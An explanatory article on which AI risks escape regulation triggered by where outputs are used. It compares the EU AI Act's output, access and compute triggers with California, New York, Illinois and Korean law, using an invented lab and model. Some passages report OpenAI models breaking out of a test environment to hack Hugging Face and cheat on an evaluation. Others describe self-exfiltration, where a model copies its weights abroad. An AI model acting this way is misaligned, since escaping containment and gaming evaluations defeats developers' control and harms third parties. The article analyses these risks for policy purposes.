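# Which risks escape AI regulation that applies where outputs are used?

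## What decides whether an AI law applies?

AI regulation is the law that governs companies that build or use artificial intelligence. The builder, the user and the people affected are often under different governments. A recruiter in London can use a model trained in California to rank job applicants in Madrid. So every AI law needs a trigger, which is a fact that brings a particular company, model or act under it.

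The best-known case is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls it the first comprehensive AI law in the world. Under one of its triggers, the Act covers a company with no office in Europe if someone in the EU uses the output of its AI system. This rule suits a credit score or a translated contract, which does its good or harm where someone relies on it. It works much less well when a lab keeps its strongest model to itself, uses it to design the next one, or publishes it for anyone to download, or when a model acts on computers without permission. In all these cases, harm could begin before anyone in Europe has used an output, which raises the question of whether another trigger would work better.

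### Scope and duty

A law's scope determines whether it applies to someone, and its duties are what it then requires of them. People tend to confuse the two, but a company can be clearly within scope and have almost no duties.

A firm that sells an email spam filter in France supplies an AI system on the EU market, so the AI Act applies to it. But the Commission classes spam filters as minimal or no risk, along with AI-enabled video games and the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU, and the Act introduces no rules for that class. The firm still has a light duty under Article 4 of the Act, whose amended wording appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. It must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but it need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level, so an afternoon's training would probably be enough.

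Some legal duties have been enacted but do not apply yet. The EU AI Act classes software that sorts CVs as "high-risk" and imposes obligations on risk assessment, record-keeping and human oversight. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, and those obligations now begin on 2 December 2027.

A covered developer's duties can also depend on whether it releases its model and how much revenue it has. California's Senate Bill 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Such a developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, but only when it makes the model available to outsiders. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties. For instance, they must publish and follow a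 plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessment they make of the risks from their own internal use.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is a trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A system is the model plus the software that lets someone use it. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97*, one of the explanatory paragraphs printed before the Act's binding articles, gives a user interface as an example of such an addition. One model can be part of many systems with quite different risks, according to *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The distinction matters because the Act's output trigger covers providers and deployers of AI *systems* and does not mention models.

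The EU AI Act calls models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots, "general-purpose AI models". Its strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly those that are among the most capable and could do damage on a large scale. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train.

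EU law also separates providers from deployers. In the European Commission's example of a CV-screening tool, the company that develops the tool is the provider, and a bank that uses it is a deployer. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and then either places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Placing on the market means making the system or model available in the EU for the first time. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including a provider's own use in the EU. A company that develops a model and does neither is, on the wording of the definition, not a provider. A company that uses a system it built can be both provider and deployer.

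### Four triggers

Under an output trigger, a law applies because someone uses an AI system's output in the regulator's territory. For example, a recruitment agency in Toronto might run CV-ranking software on its own computers and email the ranked list to a client in Lyon. The client would use the list to choose interviewees, but the software would stay in Canada and only the agency would operate it. Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act covers foreign providers and deployers when their systems' output is used in the EU.

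With a compute trigger, what counts is how much arithmetic went into training the model. Road law does something similar with lorries: above a certain weight the driver needs a different licence, whatever the load and wherever it is going. The unit is the floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. For many large language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a rule of thumb:

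C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to learn from one token. Running the model forwards takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. In one worked example from the European Commission, training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations. California's threshold of 10^26 is more than a thousand times higher.

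Under a domicile trigger, a law applies because the developer is based in the territory or does the relevant work there, even if it sells all its products abroad. The AI Act has a version of this for users of AI. It covers deployers established or located in the EU, so it applies to a Hamburg insurer that uses an AI system to write letters to customers in Brazil.

With an access trigger, a law applies because people in the territory get access to the model or a service that runs on it. A typical case is a student in Lisbon who installs an American company's chatbot on her phone. The EU's "placing on the market" is an access trigger. Under the Commission's guidelines, it includes offering an app in an app store, a cloud service or a downloadable file.

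Real laws combine these conditions in different ways. Under Article 2 of the AI Act, any one of access, the deployer's location or the use of outputs is enough for the law to apply, and compute mainly affects how heavy the resulting duties are. California's conditions build on one another. Compute brings a developer into scope, revenue determines how extensive its duties are, and giving outsiders access to a model triggers the duty to publish a report on it. A company therefore has to avoid all three EU triggers to stay outside the AI Act, whereas in California it escapes a duty if it misses any one of the conditions for that duty. Even where a trigger is met, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, or to systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

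### Four situations that strain them

Most AI law is written for cases where a developer supplies a customer, who then uses the product on or for somebody. Each of the four situations below lacks part of that chain.

The simplest case is internal deployment, where only the company that developed a model uses it. This may last a few months or the model's whole life. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and treats the Act's coverage of such use as an open question.

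A research agent is an AI system that carries out research tasks over many steps with little human direction. People worry most about the use of these agents in AI research, because models that help build more capable successors might speed up progress until humans can no longer understand or control the result. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and, because it has some form of interface, also count as an AI system.

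Open-weight release means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall the copies and cannot reliably know who is running them or for what purpose.

People often use the same name for two different ways a model can get out of its developer's control. In one, a containment failure, the model acts on outside systems without permission while its weights stay with the developer. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that this happened in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. According to OpenAI (2026), one of them was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype afterwards.

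In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to computers that its developer does not control, so switching off the original no longer solves the problem. Jan Leike's essay, shared in *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self-Exfiltration*, explains why. The developer could contact whoever runs the computers, but they might not answer or might refuse to help. Copies and backups are so easy to make, and so hard to find, that the loss is probably irreversible. Leike also points out that the model may be following instructions, since a person inside or outside the lab could tell it to leave. California's statute also lists the exfiltration of weights and loss of control as separate reportable incidents, though both count only if someone dies or is injured.

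### Lab A and its model

Lab A is an invented company for comparing these situations. It has its head office in California, an office in Dublin and $2 billion in annual revenue. It has trained a general-purpose model, M, with about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. By the rule of thumb above, training a one-trillion-parameter model on about 18.3 trillion tokens would take that many operations. At the speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes for Nvidia's H100 chip, this would take roughly 25,000 chips running for 103 days.

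These figures put M at eleven times the EU's line for presumed systemic risk and a mere 10% above California's line. Lab A's revenue is four times what California requires for its heavier duties. What happens to M next comes in four variants:

- Only Lab A's own staff use M. It matters whether the Dublin office is among them, because the EU's definition of putting into service covers a provider's own use of a system inside the Union.
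- M works as a research agent and does the research for its successor, with Lab A's researchers setting goals and looking over results.
- Lab A publishes M's weights on a public website.
- M copies itself to a server abroad, without Lab A's permission.

For each trigger, the questions are whether it applies to Lab A in that variant and, if so, whether it brings a duty that fits the risk. For example, EU law requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are talking to a machine, but that duty would do nothing about a copy of M on a foreign server.

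The last question is whether the duty applies before the harm occurs. California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report about M would therefore reach the authorities after M had left Lab A's machines. The same law also requires large developers to publish, as part of their risk plans, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer by internal or external parties. Lab A would have to do this while M was still on its own machines.

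## What does a rule about where outputs are used reach?

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act's other main triggers follow older product-safety law, which depends on whether someone has put a product on the market and where its users are. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, calls the output rule novel and compares it to a long-arm statute, the American term for a law that gives courts power over people elsewhere.

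### The case behind the rule

EU legislators explain in *Recital 22*, on the European Commission's website, that they were worried about outsourcing. In their example, a company in the EU contracts out a task to a company abroad and sends it data lawfully collected in the EU. The foreign company processes the data with an AI system that would count as high-risk and sends back the result, but the system itself is never placed on the market, put into service or used in the EU. Without a special rule, a European firm could escape the AI Act by moving its processing abroad, while people in the EU were still affected by the results.

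A recruitment agency in Toronto uses AI software to rank CVs for a client in Lyon. Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers providers that supply AI systems in the EU, so it does not apply, because nobody supplies the software there. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers in the EU, and the agency is in Canada. The Lyon client is probably not a deployer either. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used. In one of the Commission's examples, a company that commissions an advertisement and lets the advertising agency decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The Lyon client is in much the same position.

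The output trigger brings the agency within the Act's scope as a deployer and the software's developer as a provider, because the client uses the ranked list in France. Without the trigger, an applicant in Lyon could lose a job to an error in that list, and nobody in the chain would have had a duty under the Act. The Act's high-risk duties include record-keeping and human oversight, which would be sensible protections against a bad ranking, but these duties do not apply yet.

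Other ordinary cases work the same way. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), written about the draft Act, gives the example of a foreign company that assesses medical risks for an EU insurer. Okoro and Radeljić (2026), in *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe*, discuss a European lender that relies on a credit score produced by a firm in Lagos or Nairobi.

### Who is a provider abroad?

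The AI Act's definition of "deployer" has no territorial element, so it is easy to apply to a foreign company. "Provider" is harder to apply, because a developer becomes one only by placing a system or model on the market or putting a system into service. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, the definition of "placing on the market" refers expressly to the *Union* market, and the definition of "putting into service" can also be read as limited to the Union.

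On a strict reading, a foreign developer that has not placed a system on the market or put one into service in the EU is not a provider, so the output trigger would almost never apply to one. That can't be what legislators meant, because according to Recital 22 the output trigger exists for such systems. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission also treats foreign providers as subject to the Act when someone uses their systems' output in the EU. A court would probably agree, but a lab could still argue for the strict reading if a regulator tried to apply the output trigger to a system that the lab had never supplied to anyone.

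### What counts as output?

The Act does not define output separately. Its definition of an AI system lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, and Recital 12 adds only that outputs reflect the different functions a system performs. This is broad enough to cover a credit score, a translated contract or a thermostat setting.

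The word "output" may also cover an agent's actions. The European Commission counts both content and actions as output when it explains what it means for a system to interact with people. On that reading, if an agent in Texas cancels a hotel booking in Rome, both the cancellation and the email confirming it would be outputs. But the Commission was writing about chatbots and similar systems, and a court might not apply this reading to the territorial rule.

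*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes companies putting a human decision-maker between the AI and the EU, so that people in the EU arguably rely on a human's decision. This would not work if a manager simply approved the software's ranking and forwarded it, because a recommendation is itself an output and the client in Lyon would still receive it. It might work if the Toronto recruiter read the ranking, interviewed the candidates herself and sent the client her own opinion, because the software's output would have stayed in Canada even though it shaped the result.

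### What does "used in the Union" mean?

The Act doesn't define "used" either, and Okoro and Radeljić list its meaning among the questions that still need careful interpretation. The most natural reading, that someone uses an output wherever they read it or act on it, works for outsourcing but is awkward when the foreign company wants the output for itself.

Suppose that a Toronto manufacturer is hiring an engineer for its own plant in Lyon. Its head office ranks the applicants with AI and tells the winner to report for work. The list never leaves Toronto, yet the applicants and the job are in France. Bartylla calls this "AI-offshoring", as opposed to "AI-outsourcing", where the output goes to a customer in the EU. An easy fix would be to say that an output is used in the EU whenever it puts someone in the EU at risk. He rejects that for most cases, and proposes a test with three parts:

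- If the system controls a physical environment, its output is used where that environment is.
- If another EU law covers the activity and addresses essentially similar risks, the output is used in the EU only when that other law applies. Data-protection, banking and anti-discrimination law would often settle the matter.
- In the remaining cases, such as deep fakes, the output is used where the affected person is.

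Under this test, the AI Act would apply to the Toronto manufacturer if EU employment or data-protection law already covered its hiring for Lyon. Bartylla argues that companies could then predict when the Act applies, and that it would not upset the balances legislators have struck in other laws. Banking law, for instance, exempts foreign banks when the customer approaches them first.

Bartylla's rule for physical systems leaves some risks to people in Europe uncovered. Suppose AI controls the cooling of a server farm outside the EU on which European hospitals rely. A failure could harm patients in Europe, but under his rule the output is used where the servers are, so the clause does not apply. Bartylla accepts this as what the wording requires. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer, and until it does, his test is one scholar's proposal.

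### "Is used" or "intended to be used"?

Article 2(1)(c) of the EU AI Act applies where an output "is used" in the Union, but under Recital 22 the Act should apply to the extent that the output is "intended to be used in the Union". Hickman and Harper, lawyers at White & Case, noted this mismatch in *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* before the Act was officially published in 2024. They cite the recital by its draft number, 11, and the final version keeps the wording about intent.

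One example is a British graphic designer who uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. The customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there. On a literal reading, the AI Act now applies to the designer, who had no idea this would happen. A contract forbidding use in the EU would not prevent this, since the customer could break it. By contrast, the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour, so it generally applies only to those that target the EU.

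The difference in wording decides some cases and not others:

| Case | Article: output "is used" in the EU | Recital: output "intended to be used" in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto agency ranks CVs, and its Lyon client uses the list | Yes | Yes |
| Moroccan customer takes a British designer's logo to France | Yes | No |
| Toronto agency ranks CVs for Lyon, but the client cancels and never opens the list | No | Yes |
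| Advertising firm in Brazil posts a deep fake on the open internet for Brazilians, and people in Spain watch it | Probably | Doubtful |

In EU law a recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it. The cancelled job therefore stays outside the Act, whatever the agency intended. The logo is a harder case, because a court could use the recital to read "is used" more narrowly. Bartylla reports that the European Parliament's version put the intent condition in the article itself, and that negotiators moved it to the recital in the final talks. They may have rejected it as a legal requirement, or they may still have wanted courts to apply it in a softer form.

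It is also unclear whose intention would count. A provider generally doesn't care where its customers' results end up, so Bartylla looks to the deployer or private user. He thinks it should be enough that they know they are using the output in the EU, and he expects most of them to know. That may be true of the person who finally uses an output, but the British designer, who is the deployer of the image generator, is less likely to know where the finished work is used after handing it over.

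In July 2026 the European Commission gave a partial answer in non-binding guidelines on the Act's transparency duties. It said that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use should not, by itself, impose these duties on a foreign provider that hasn't supplied its system in the EU. Foreign deployers have transparency duties if they foresee that people will see and use the output in the EU, but not if it arrives through unforeseeable channels outside their control. The Commission counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as foreseeing its use in the EU, so the Brazilian firm would have to label its video. The British designer would have no such duty. Because the guidelines cover only transparency, they leave open whether a foreign CV-ranking company could rely on the same reasoning in 2027.

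### Does the clause catch too much?

Law firms have complained about the output trigger since before the Act was in force. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, written after the transparency duties began in August 2026, gives the example of someone generating a single image with an American, Indian or Chinese system and somebody else sharing it on social media in the EU. Read literally, the Act could then apply to the system's original provider. Even a small company could face duties under the Act and, in some circumstances, have to pay for a representative in the EU.

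Developers also have a practical problem, since they have to design their systems before they can know where people will use the outputs (*AI Act for the Working Programmer*, 2024). A car maker knows which countries it ships to, but the developer of a writing assistant doesn't know where its customers' text will be used.

Slaughter and May ask what a provider must do to benefit from the Commission's exception for unauthorised use, since terms of service that forbid use in the EU may not be enough. The firm points to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), under which a provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. The comparison is limited because the draft deals with what a system is for, not where people use its output, and its warning applies to providers whose marketing or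 examples promote the uses that their terms exclude. A provider that forbids use in the EU and doesn't advertise there is in a better position than those providers.

Bartylla bases his second reply on proportionality, the principle in EU law that a burden must not go further than its purpose justifies. The person who uses the output triggers the rule, but the provider bears most of the consequences. He argues that this goes too far if the provider has done everything reasonable to keep its outputs out of the EU, for example by putting warnings in the system. His reading would be fairer than the literal rule, but no court has yet adopted it.

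The complaint also loses some force when scope is separated from duty, because the AI Act requires little of the British designer even if it applies to her. A logo is not normally a deep fake, so she would have no label to add. She would have to take some measures to support AI literacy among any staff and avoid the Act's prohibited practices, which is not hard for a logo designer. The Act requires more of providers of image generators, who must put machine-readable marks on generated content. A company that breaches the transparency duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

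These duties already affect products outside Europe. Slaughter and May report that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, decided to watermark generated text worldwide and linked the decision to the AI Act. The law firm adds that running a separate model for each region can take a lot of computing power, so avoiding that may have mattered as much as the law. It also expects some providers to delay or withhold features for European customers.

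Contracts extend the Act's influence further. Okoro and Radeljić expect European customers to ask African suppliers for evidence on data quality, testing and human oversight, even where the Act may not apply to those suppliers. The strength of this pressure depends on how much a supplier wants to keep its European customers.

### What the clause requires in December 2026

Bringing a foreign company within scope matters only if some duty is then in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the heaviest duties on AI systems. It left the output trigger alone. In Article 2 it replaced paragraphs 2 and 7 and added a paragraph 13, while paragraph 1, which contains all the main territorial triggers, stayed as it was. The timetable is now as follows:

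| Date | What applies | Example for a company abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices and AI literacy | A dating app matches EU users with a banned form of biometric categorisation |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | An advertising firm shows a celebrity deep fake in the EU |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on intimate images of people without their consent | A company uses AI to make such images, and customers in the EU receive them |
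| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses such as recruitment, education and credit | A Toronto agency ranks CVs for Lyon |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | A foreign clinic sends a European hospital results from an AI-based diagnostic device |

Some recent writing still gives the dates from before the delay. Okoro and Radeljić, writing in October 2026, list high-risk requirements among the rules that began to apply in August 2026. Cooley, a law firm, says the requirements were delayed because the technical standards were unfinished and companies would have had to prove compliance against benchmarks that did not exist.

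The high-risk duties will also exempt systems placed on the market or put into service before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Toronto agency might therefore be able to keep using unchanged software without high-risk duties after December 2027. This is unclear because the exception depends on the same definitions of market placement and service that fit foreign providers poorly.

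Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts outputs that people in the EU use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also exempts foreign public authorities when they share results under law-enforcement agreements with adequate safeguards, and systems built solely for scientific research, including their output.

### Systems and models

The larger gap comes from the word "systems" in Article 2(1)(c), which Bartylla reads as leaving out general-purpose models, although Article 2(1)(a) names them. The duties written for the most severe risks apply to models. Under Article 55, a provider of a systemic-risk model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

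Suppose a chemicals company in Munich emails questions to Lab A's staff in California, who put them to Lab A's model M, look over the answers and send back a report. The company uses M's output in Germany, so Lab A is within the scope of the AI Act. It must support its staff's AI literacy and avoid prohibited practices, and as a provider it may have to mark the generated text. These duties have little to do with whether M could help someone make a weapon, or whether Lab A could stop M from copying itself.

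If Lab A instead gives the Munich company a login, it places M on the EU market and Article 55 applies. The only difference could be that the company types the questions itself, while the questions, the answers and M's dangerous capabilities stay the same.

The European Commission might have another way to apply Article 55. Recital 97 exempts a developer from the model duties when it uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. M is essential to Lab A's reports, so the Commission could argue that Lab A has in effect placed M on the market. This argument would stretch the access trigger, and it would depend on Lab A having a paying customer. Use of the output by someone in Germany would not be enough.

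Writing "AI systems and general-purpose AI models" in the clause would have made the over-reach problem much worse. A lab in Seoul or San Francisco might have taken on the EU's heaviest model duties because one customer shared one paragraph in Vienna. Article 55 also requires testing and security work that takes months, and the first use of an output in Europe is a poor time to start it. The drafters therefore had some reason to tie these duties to a deliberate decision to enter the market. As a result, the EU's output trigger, despite its worldwide reach, covers the British designer more easily than the risks of M.

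The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply to systems and not explicitly to models, so the European Commission can only encourage the makers of general-purpose models to build in tools for marking outputs as AI-generated. For models with systemic risk, the Commission says such tools may be part of the risk reduction that Article 55 requires, but that requirement applies only if the developer has placed the model on the EU market.

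### South Korea's broader wording

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Unlike the EU's law, its territorial rule, in Article 4, does not mention output, though Slaughter and May see similarities between the two laws in their risk tiers and transparency duties.

If a foreign company runs a chatbot popular in Seoul and switches off one of its safety filters to save money, a regulator applying the Korean rule can start from that decision, which was made abroad but affects users in Korea. The regulator doesn't have to find a particular answer that somebody relied on. A rule about effects would also make it easier to deal with the manufacturer in Toronto that hires for its own overseas plant, because it would not matter where anybody read the list.

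But Korea's wording is no clearer than Europe's. Almost any popular AI product has some effect on a market, so a company could make the same complaint about over-reach. The Korean rule requires an effect rather than an output, and a model that a foreign lab keeps secret may have no effect on Korean users for a year, then a severe one.

### What the output trigger depends on

Article 2(1)(c) works well only when there is an identifiable output, a person who uses it, a place where they use it, and harm that comes after that use. The CV-ranking case meets all these conditions, but a frontier lab can cause harm when they are not met.

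If M helps to design its successor, its output is thousands of code changes and experimental results that end up inside another model. Nobody can pick out M's contribution and say where a customer used it. Pistillo considers whether the clause might cover a foreign developer that shares internal output in the EU, which would matter for Lab A because it has staff in Dublin. Lab A could avoid the question by keeping that work in California.

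When OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026, they sent commands to another company's computers. The commands may well count as outputs, but no customer had asked for them, and it would be odd to call Hugging Face, the victim, their "user". The place of use is just as hard to identify when a model has copied itself to servers in several countries and can move again before anyone works out which law applies.

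Timing is the hardest of these to fix by redrafting the clause. If the Toronto software treats women unfairly, a regulator can investigate after the first complaint and have the software corrected before the next round of hiring. The damage is limited, though the early victims suffer a real injustice. But if M has escaped from Lab A, the first output to reach Europe might be an attack on a hospital, and by then Lab A can no longer switch M off.

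## What does a training-compute threshold catch?

Before Lab A trains M, it has to book thousands of chips for several months, so it knows roughly how much computation the training will take long before anyone uses M's output. A law that depends on this number can apply while M is still being planned, which is a large part of the appeal of compute thresholds. The EU and three American states use them to decide which models face their heaviest duties.

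### The three lines

| Operations | Where | What crossing the line does |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, which brings duties on documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data |
| 10^25 | EU | Creates a presumption of systemic risk, which brings duties on notification, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois | Makes the model a "frontier model"; the heaviest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million |

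The European Commission's lowest compute threshold is 10^23 operations. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than that and the model can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data takes about that many operations. The threshold is only an indication, and what the model can do matters more. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose, because it does only one job. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission had first suggested 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of the small models it was based on, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

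Crossing the 10^25 line creates a legal presumption, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total before their main training run, so if Lab A plans to sell M in Europe, it would normally have to notify before M exists. Lab A may argue that M is an exception because it is not among the most capable models, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Arguing that good safeguards make M safe would not help, because the Commission considers a model that needs safeguards to reduce systemic risk to still have that risk.

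Three American states use a threshold ten times higher. The definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which revised the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the governor signed the Illinois law in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though many of the Illinois duties start only in 2028.

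All three states add the revenue test, which covers the previous calendar year and includes affiliated companies. A start-up with $3 billion from investors but no revenue could therefore train a model as large as M and be a frontier developer, but not a "large" one. In California and New York it would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to large developers. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law instead covered companies that spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. That test would have included the start-up.

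### Working out the total

The rule of thumb from the first section, six operations per parameter per training token, gives a quick estimate. Suppose that Lab A built M with 500 billion parameters and pre-trained it on 20 trillion tokens. If M is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token, the sum is:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25

This is six times the EU's threshold for systemic risk but only 60% of the American threshold. Lab A then adds reinforcement learning, in which M attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever produced the good attempts. If this takes another 5 × 10^25 operations, M reaches 1.1 × 10^26, crossing the American threshold when the reinforcement learning is four-fifths done. M is then a frontier model in all three states, because their definitions count compute the developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning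 and other material modifications. If Lab A had planned to use all this compute from the start, it would be a frontier developer in California from the first day of training, since the definition covers compute that a developer "intends to use".

The reinforcement-learning figure depends on whether Lab A counts the computing used to generate M's attempts as well as the computing used to train M on them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes six. With 12.5 trillion tokens of attempts, generation comes to 1.25 × 10^25 operations and training to 3.75 × 10^25. If Lab A left out generation, M's total would be 9.75 × 10^25, just below the state threshold. The state laws refer to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both parts, but they don't specify this.

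The Commission's guidelines go into more detail. A provider should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Compute spent on | Counts towards the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
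| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans | No |

If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, but it could exclude that compute by publishing the data. The exception for lessons learnt by humans may not cover experiments that M runs as a research agent and uses to improve its successor. No human may have learnt anything from them, so their compute arguably counts towards the successor's total.

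Estimates may also be off by 30%, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, a method of estimation, or a margin of error.

### Modifying someone else's model

Companies often adapt a model that another company trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

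A third of M's training compute is about 3.7 × 10^25 operations. To use that much, a company would have to fine-tune M on about 12 trillion tokens, more than half as many as Lab A used for pre-training. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model like M takes on the systemic-risk duties itself, including notification.

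The threshold drops if the adapter can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute. For a systemic-risk model, it is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. A company adapting M without that information therefore faces a threshold eleven times lower than if it had it, so Lab A could create duties for its customers by keeping the figure secret.

California and New York have no such fraction. They add the compute used for any later modification to that of the original training run, so by compute alone even a slightly altered copy of M would be a frontier model. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have themselves used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a firm that only briefly fine-tunes M probably isn't one. Cooley still advises companies that modify frontier models to check whether the New York law covers them.

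### Why count operations?

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) summarises the case for compute thresholds that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made in 2024. Large language models have tended to improve predictably as developers use more compute, a pattern known as scaling laws. More capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if the models pursue unintended goals. Developers can measure compute objectively and early, and outsiders can in principle check it.

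Lab A's training compute for M is 1.1 × 10^26 operations whether the company sells M, whether it only uses M to design a successor, or whether M copies itself to a server abroad. Whether the output trigger applies depends on which of these happens, and is sometimes unclear.

The weak point of a compute threshold is the link between compute and danger. Sara Hooker challenged such thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and Meyers and colleagues took up the argument a year later. They wrote for the think tank CERRE, on a project that Amazon and Microsoft supported. Both companies have an interest in looser rules, but much of the argument rests on arithmetic that anyone can check.

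### What the total leaves out

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24

This is well above the threshold for a general-purpose model, but about a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and less than 3% of the American threshold. If M was the teacher, the student could have many of the same abilities, including the dangerous ones. Meyers and colleagues think a smaller version is likely to inherit the risks of the original.

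The EU's gap is narrower than this sum suggests, because generating private training data for the student counts towards its compute, even though the teacher's own training doesn't. If M wrote all 15 trillion tokens, that alone would take 1.5 × 10^25 operations and put the student over the threshold. The student would stay below it if M wrote less than about half of the text, or if Lab A published the text. Meyers and colleagues also read the Commission's guidelines as treating a version distilled by the original provider as part of the same model. On that reading, the student escapes mainly when a different company trains it.

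New York's original law treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. At the chip speed the Commission assumes, the student model needs about 1.5 million chip-hours, so the clause would have covered it at any price above roughly $3.30 per chip-hour. Cooley reports that legislators removed the clause in the 2026 amendments, most of which brought the law closer to California's.

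Compute spent on running a finished model doesn't count either. Models can often solve harder problems if they reason for longer, or make many attempts and keep the best. The student uses about 6 × 10^13 operations to answer a question in 1,000 tokens, and a thousand times more to make 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The best of those attempts may be much better than the single answer, but the student's training total is still 2.7 × 10^24 operations, so its legal position is the same.

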